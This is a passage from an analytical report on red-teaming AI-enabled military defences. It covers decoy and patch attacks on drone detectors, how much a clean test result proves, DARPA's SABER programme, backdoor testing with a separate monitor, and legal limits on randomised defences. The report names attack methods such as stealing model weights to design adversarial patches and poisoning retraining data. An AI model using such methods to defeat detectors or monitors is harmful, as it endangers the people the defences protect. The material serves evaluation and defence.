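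The base stops almost as many flights with the markings as without them, because the radar and microphones still track the drone. A tester who looked only at the camera's model would worry most about the markings. The decoys do more damage than any other single attack because they keep the crew busy. They cause no errors in any model, since they are real drones and the software detects them correctly. A difference of one or two flights could easily be chance, but a fall from 36 to 28 is unlikely to be.

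The base then changes its software to show the crew the tracks closest to the depot first. When the red team repeats the decoy attack, the defenders stop 35 of 40 flights. The team then studies the new rule and sends its decoys towards the depot. Against this adaptive attack, the defenders stop only 30 flights, which is so close to the original 28 that the repair may have achieved nothing. Testing only the original attack would have made the repair look almost completely successful.

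The testers should also repeat the ordinary flights and the other attacks, in case the repair has made something else worse. They should be people who had no part in designing the defence, unlike the mock attackers in Boston harbour. They can screen some attacks cheaply on recordings before flying them, although digital tests of printed patches often overstated or understated how well the patches worked.

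### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent. In general, n failures in a row put the limit at about 3/n, so 30 attempts show only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

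Even a 1 percent success rate for attackers may be too high. If an enemy sends 100 drones and each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the team flies 30 times a day for ten days, flights on the same day may share weather, crew and drone design. In the extreme case, those conditions decide every result that day, so the test has only ten independent results and the limit rises from 1 percent to 26 percent.

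The calculation's most important limit is that it covers only attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test. Suppose one in 1,000 possible approaches to the base always works and the others never do. A team that picks 300 approaches at random has a 74 percent chance of finding nothing. The team would be correct to conclude that random approaches succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But an enemy who discovers the approach that works will repeat it and succeed every time.

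Something similar happened with the Go program KataGo. An old attacker lost 50 straight games to a repaired version, suggesting a success rate below about 6 percent, but after more training the attacker won nearly half its games.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to develop a red team and tools for testing military AI under realistic conditions. GARD had mainly produced tools for testing models, whereas SABER covers the whole path from sensors and training data to the machine's behaviour.

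DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may not carry over to operations. Laboratory researchers often assume that an attacker has the model's weights and complete control over its input. In the field, the attacker has to get that access first, while the light, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing. DARPA therefore treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound on success in the field. That assumption is reasonable for attacks that need perfect access, but it isn't always true, since some printed patches worked better than digital tests had predicted.

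In a presentation with the same title, Bastian (2025), the programme manager, sets out the programme's hypothesis that a red team with the latest physical, AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. According to Bastian, nobody had yet combined all four. A team that combines methods might, for example, break into a computer to steal a model's weights, then use them to design a better adversarial patch. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said that testers had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and training process around it.

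The programme has two exercises:

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar, radar | Optical cameras, possibly thermal ones |
| Main measure | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |
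| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting a week. In the first, the red team uses only existing methods to set a baseline. It adds the new tools in the other three. It gets no passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors in advance. However, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will compare several levels of knowledge, from full access to none. They will also test attacks on the data used for retraining.

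SABER measures speed and mission success, so it shows how attacks affect the mission as well as the model. But its rules exclude attacks that bypass the AI, such as taking over a vehicle's steering directly. A vehicle could therefore do well in SABER and still be easy to hack, so it also needs ordinary cybersecurity tests.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The θs are weights that add up to 1. DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10, 20 and 40 percent in the three later experiments.

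Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6, and suppose T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. The team could reach the 40 percent target by roughly halving the time and cost, without slowing the vehicle further. A defender should worry about cheaper attacks too, but needs to see P, T and C separately to know what has changed.

The design also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because by the later experiments the red team will have both new tools and more experience with the vehicle, and either could raise its score. A second team with the same experience but only the old tools would separate the two effects.

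DARPA awarded contracts of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). If the programme follows those dates and its original schedule, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should be finished by the end of November 2026.

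As of early December 2026, neither DARPA nor the three companies appear to have published any results from SABER. The public may never see the details, because participants in the exercises need secret clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication. For now, SABER provides a plan for testing military AI, but no evidence of how well it withstands attack.

### What the National Academies found in 2023

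The US Air Force had received advice on these problems before SABER began. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change AI testing across the service. It recommended giving that authority to a general or a senior civilian.

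The chapter on attacks, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), criticises existing research for relying on benchmarks that cannot simulate operational attacks. The committee found that defences trained against known attacks did not work against new ones, and that little was known about how attacks affect people working with AI. It wanted red teams to study adversaries who break into the network as well as those who stay outside and use camouflage or deception. It also warned that ordinary software and network attacks might be a larger risk than attacks designed for AI.

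The committee considered it infeasible to test for backdoors by trying every possible trigger. It suggested that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check that a separate monitor detects the model's misbehaviour. This shows whether the monitor can detect that kind of misbehaviour, though a real backdoor might cause a subtler kind.

The committee also judged that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. But it acknowledged that an attack developed on an accessible model may also work on a protected one, and later research makes its judgement less reassuring. In the Android experiments described earlier, most altered apps got past detectors that the attackers could not see inside.

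Since 2023, the Department of Defense has published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which gives test teams guidance on AI, including on how people and machines work together and whether operators trust a system the right amount. SABER, also new since 2023, addresses the complaint about unrealistic attacks. But guidance and research contracts are not evidence that any particular Air Force system has been tested better.

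### FAIREST's simulated minefield

A red team can also test how well a system recovers after a successful attack. *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), published by the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US defence research network, summarises a framework that Virginia Tech researchers developed for the period after an AI system's performance drops and before engineers permanently repair it.

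The framework turns resilience into requirements that testers can check. The system has to detect a drop in performance, identify the cause, respond and evaluate the response. Operators have to be ready to act and confident enough in the system, and someone has to make sure the response happens and then retest. At the air base, a tester could secretly degrade the camera software and measure how long the crew takes to notice, switch to another sensor and confirm the switch worked.

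In the researchers' simulation of navigating a minefield, a strategy based on their FAIREST framework encountered fewer mines than a degraded AI model did. SERC's summary doesn't show how large the difference was, because it gives no figures for the mines encountered or the number of simulated runs. Almost any sensible response, such as stopping to ask a person, should also do better than continuing to use a model that no longer works properly. Comparing FAIREST with a simple fallback of this kind would show how much the framework adds.

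The simulation should also measure time. SERC (2024) describes a similar mission in which seven student teams used ground vehicles, aircraft and AI detectors to clear a path through a minefield. The detectors' accuracy varied with the conditions, and a human expert, who was always slower but sometimes more accurate, could check the images. One of the main measures was the time to find and clear a path. In such a mission, a strategy could reduce the number of mines hit simply by sending every image to the expert, but soldiers waiting to cross might not have the time.

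### People and automated attackers

An automated red team can make far more attempts than people can, and repeat them after every software update. Automated attackers kept finding new weaknesses in KataGo after repairs, and others broke into test networks within an hour. But an automated attacker usually needs a copy of the system to attack repeatedly and a score to measure its progress. If the score measures how often a camera misses a drone, the attacker will not discover that cutting the power to the control room would work better.

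People are better than automated tools at questioning the assumptions behind a test. Hamas's attack on the Gaza border combined rockets, drones, snipers and jamming, and an automated test that attacked only the camera software could not have produced that plan. People can also turn an automated finding into a method that is easier to use. For example, a Go expert learned from one how to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

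These results suggest using both people and programs, but they don't show which finds more weaknesses for the same money, because none of the experiments gave both the same target, access, time and budget. A fair comparison would do that, then count the different weaknesses each found and measure how much each weakness harmed the mission.

Bastian hopes that SABER will eventually produce an AI agent that recommends which attacks a red team should use on a given system. His presentation contrasts this with choosing attacks at random, which is easy to improve on. The agent would be more useful if it chose better attacks than experienced testers do. SABER's exercises could test this by having the agent plan some attacks and testers plan others, since they already measure time, cost and effect.

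### Does red-teaming improve systems in the field?

The published evidence that red teams find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they make systems in service safer. A fault has to be reported, repaired and retested before the system improves, and the repair may not last, as KataGo's developers found. In Boston, the mock attackers' advice came at the same time as the new schedules, so the effect of the advice alone is unknown.

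SABER may not settle the question either. DARPA told bidders that making the tested systems more robust is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share its findings with the developers. The score could even discourage repairs. If the developers fixed every reported fault between experiments, the attacks would probably work less well, and the red team could miss its target of a 40 percent increase. DARPA could avoid this by running the old attacks against both the original and repaired versions, and reporting the developers' progress separately.

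Real attacks on any one base are too rare to show whether red-teaming helped. A more practical study would take 20 similar bases and choose ten at random for red-teaming and repairs in the first year. At the end of that year, before the other ten had their turn, a new red team would attack all 20 without knowing which had already taken part. The team would need to be new because the original one might repeat the attacks that the first ten bases had learned to stop. The researchers would then compare how many drones got through in each group.

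## What does unpredictability cost the defender's own side?

A red team can judge a defence only against a statement of what it should do. Commanders, crews, allies and courts need similar information, and all of it would help an enemy. But they need different parts of it at different times:

| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Every action the system may take, and the harm each could do | Before switching it on |
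| Crews and allied pilots | What the system will do near them that night | Before they go out |
| Testers | The options, their probabilities and what should trigger them | Before it enters service |
| Courts and investigators | What the system did, and why | Afterwards |

Only the crews and pilots need to know a particular night's random choice in advance, and that choice is the main thing to hide from the enemy.

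### The case against random defences

Operators may stop trusting a system they can't predict. Some users of PROTECT, the Boston patrol software, suspected a fault when its schedules were working properly. The doubt could be more serious with weapons, because a crew that sees a gun fire at one drone but not at an identical one a minute later may switch the system off. For choices made hours ahead, such as where to park a launcher, the software can show the crew its choice. It can't explain a choice in the seconds before a shot, so randomness suits those decisions poorly.

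Randomness can also hide faults. Suppose a system should choose between two positions with equal probability, but it picks the same one on 14 of 20 nights. A working system would favour one position at least that strongly about 12 percent of the time, so the crew can't tell whether anything is wrong. Tests can also miss faults in options the system rarely picks. If it picks a faulty option 5 percent of the time, there is a 21 percent chance that it won't pick that option in 30 test runs. Testers can avoid this by forcing the system to use each option in turn.

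The hardest objection to answer is that unpredictability could alarm a rival in a crisis. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI systems with unpredictable outputs may escalate conflicts. That warning is about systems that misbehave, but a neighbouring country may not be able to tell misbehaviour from deliberate randomness. If a base near a border switches on its missile-guidance radars at random hours to surprise drone pilots, the neighbour might think it is preparing to attack. The defender can exclude such actions from its random choices and tell the neighbour so, but the neighbour may not believe a promise it can't check, and the promise also reveals to an enemy what the defence won't do.

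### Random choice within fixed limits

The main reply to these objections is a design that fixes the limits of the system's behaviour and randomises only within them:

1. The commander, with safety and legal advisers, lists the possible actions and removes any that are unacceptable.
2. Testers try every remaining action, and the defender publishes the limits, at least to allies and everyone else who has to rely on them.
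3. The system draws among the permitted actions with fixed probabilities, and the defender keeps each draw secret until it no longer matters.
4. The system logs the draw, the sensor data and the action for later review.

Suppose an interceptor team can wait at one of three positions, and a raid may come from the north or the south.

| Position | Northern raids stopped | Southern raids stopped | Most people under falling debris |
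|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 8 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 60 |

The commander sets a limit of ten people, which rules out C. If the team always waits at A, the enemy comes from the south and the team stops only 30 percent of raids. Always waiting at B is just as bad against raids from the north. If the team tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, it stops 60 percent of raids from either direction. An enemy who has seen the whole table still doesn't know which side is weak tonight. If the estimates are right, the commander knows before the toss that the debris can endanger at most eight people.

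The limit reduces protection, because C would have stopped 80 percent of raids without any randomness. Someone still has to decide how much protection to give up for safety, but can now decide before the raid.

The log makes faults much easier to find. If it includes the random number behind each draw, a reviewer can rerun the software with the same number and sensor data, and should get the same action. A different action is evidence of a fault, even after a single night. To show that nobody rewrote the log after an accident, the system can send a cryptographic fingerprint of each draw to an outside body beforehand. The fingerprint has to cover a long secret number as well as the position. Otherwise an enemy who obtained the fingerprint could compute the fingerprints of positions A and B and see which matched.

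Under this design, actions that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance if two draws send interceptors through the same airspace. Combinations are easier to test if the list of options is short, since four independent choices with five options each produce 625 of them. The limits also have to hold when the sensors are wrong. A rule against firing at airliners fails if the software mistakes an airliner for a drone, but a rule against firing above a certain height may still protect the airliner.

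### The three aircraft shot down over Kuwait

Allies need to know about each other's movements even when neither side is randomising anything. On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

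It is less clear how the mistake happened. CENTCOM did not specify whether the weapons came from the ground or from another aircraft, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The War Zone, a military news site, could not confirm this but found it consistent with the damage to one of the downed jets. The Kuwaiti jet may have been responding to Iranian drones when it fired three missiles, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

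Janes reports that Iranian pilots later claimed their low-level air raid had confused the Kuwaitis, but the pilots had an obvious reason to boast. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, and no official findings appear to be public. No one appears to have publicly blamed AI. If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a human pilot fired the missiles.

The incident is therefore not evidence against automated defences, but it does show that allies can lose track of each other when friendly jets, enemy jets, missiles and drones share the sky. The same can happen within one country's forces. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. He also notes that a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s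 in December 2024.

Random choices would make coordination harder if allies didn't hear about them in time. Suppose friendly aircraft come home through one of four corridors, chosen at random each night, and an encrypted message tells allied missile crews which one. A crew that misses the message and guesses will be wrong three times out of four. It could hold its fire in all four corridors, but then an enemy who knew the corridors could fly through any of them.

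Military aircraft also carry equipment that answers a radio challenge with a coded reply. The code is secret, so an enemy can't easily fake the reply, but any ally with the right equipment can check it. This is closer to what a defender wants from unpredictability, though allies won't recognise an aircraft whose equipment is broken or jammed.

An enemy might also cause such accidents on purpose. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the Secretary of Defense in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases or airspace. Besides trying to get a drone past a defence, a red team could test for this by trying to make the defence fire at a friendly aircraft.

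### What the law of war requires

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements for military AI. People should be able to predict what a system will do and understand why it does it. Holland Michel also asks how much of each a weapon needs in a given use, and how to assure it.

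The difference between hard to predict and hard to explain matters here, because limits and logs deal well with random choices but don't explain a neural network's answers. A coin toss between two positions is easy to understand but impossible to predict. A neural network may give the same answer to the same image every time, for reasons nobody can explain.

No treaty in force specifically covers autonomous weapons, and countries have not agreed on how to define them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The general law of war still applies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, covers violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm compared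 with the military advantage. To do this, they have to foresee the likely effects of each permitted action, but they don't need to know which one the system will randomly select.

A lawyer could still object to the coin toss in the example, because debris from B may fall on eight people and debris from A on only two. If both positions gave the same protection, it would be hard to justify ever using B. The commander's military reason for using B here is that using both positions doubles the share of raids stopped, from 30 to 60 percent. But when setting the probabilities, the planner should consider the difference in risk between the positions, as well as check that each one falls below a fixed limit.

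These rules are harder to apply to the detector. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its outcome. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable results, including violations of international law. Carefully randomising the response would not solve either problem.

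### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires tests that give enough confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area that its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. Relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources. A random choice within tested limits seems compatible with these requirements, provided that "as anticipated" refers to the permitted range of actions and not to each individual action.

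The directive adds work for defenders who keep changing a system so that the enemy is always practising against an old version. Testers have to examine each new operating state, and a substantial change to the algorithms can require a new senior review. But the directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the algorithms rapidly, so it doesn't favour leaving a system unchanged.

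A senior review requires three top officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before it enters service. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they protect occupied bases from sudden or mass attacks by shooting at objects, such as drones. Many air-base defences would therefore skip the senior review but still need testing. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

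Outsiders also can't easily check how well the review process works. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have changed its practice without publishing anything.

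A bill in Congress would put some of the requirements into law. A Senate committee's draft requires a way to intervene or end an attack, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The records would be especially useful for reviewing random choices. The House version is less specific, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun. A law would be more durable than a directive, which the executive branch can waive or quietly revise without Congress, as a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out.

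### When jamming also cuts off the operator

Onboard guidance lets an interceptor finish an attack after jamming has cut its radio link, but the operator would need that link to call the attack off.

The directive treats an interceptor as semi-autonomous if it homes in on a target chosen by an operator, and as autonomous if it chooses its own target. An autonomous interceptor counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets someone step in before it does unacceptable damage. Jamming can prevent anyone from stepping in during flight, so a weapon that is supervised on the test range may be unsupervised in battle.

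Even officials have misunderstood the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 a colonel in its counter-drone office said that a person had to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. The 2023 version of the policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition.

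Suppose a base launches 1,000 interceptors and loses the link to 400 of them, and 0.5 percent of all the targets are friendly aircraft. If interceptors abort when they lose the link, the enemy can stop those 400 by jamming alone. If they continue, about two of the 400 will be chasing friendly aircraft, and nobody can call them off.

The link's value depends on how often operators would use it in time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, argues that short decision times and excessive trust in machines lead operators to approve the machine's decisions without checking them. If operators would catch only one in five mistakes, losing the link would cause an average of 0.4 extra attacks on friendly aircraft in this example, rather than the two it would cause if they caught every mistake. Onboard autonomy then looks less dangerous by comparison, but only because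 human supervision was already weak. Testers could measure the link's value in a simulator by revealing after launch that some targets are friendly and counting how often operators stop the attack.

Limits set before launch can replace some of the lost control. If an interceptor flying at 150 metres per second shuts down its motor and disarms itself ten seconds after losing its link, it can fly at most 1.5 km further under power. The base can try to keep friendly aircraft out of that area. With a 20-second timer, the interceptor could still reach its target if jamming began earlier, but the area to keep clear would extend to 3 km. The designer could also program the interceptor not to cross a boundary on a map, but unlike a timer, this limit could fail if the enemy is also jamming the satellite signals that the interceptor uses to find its position.
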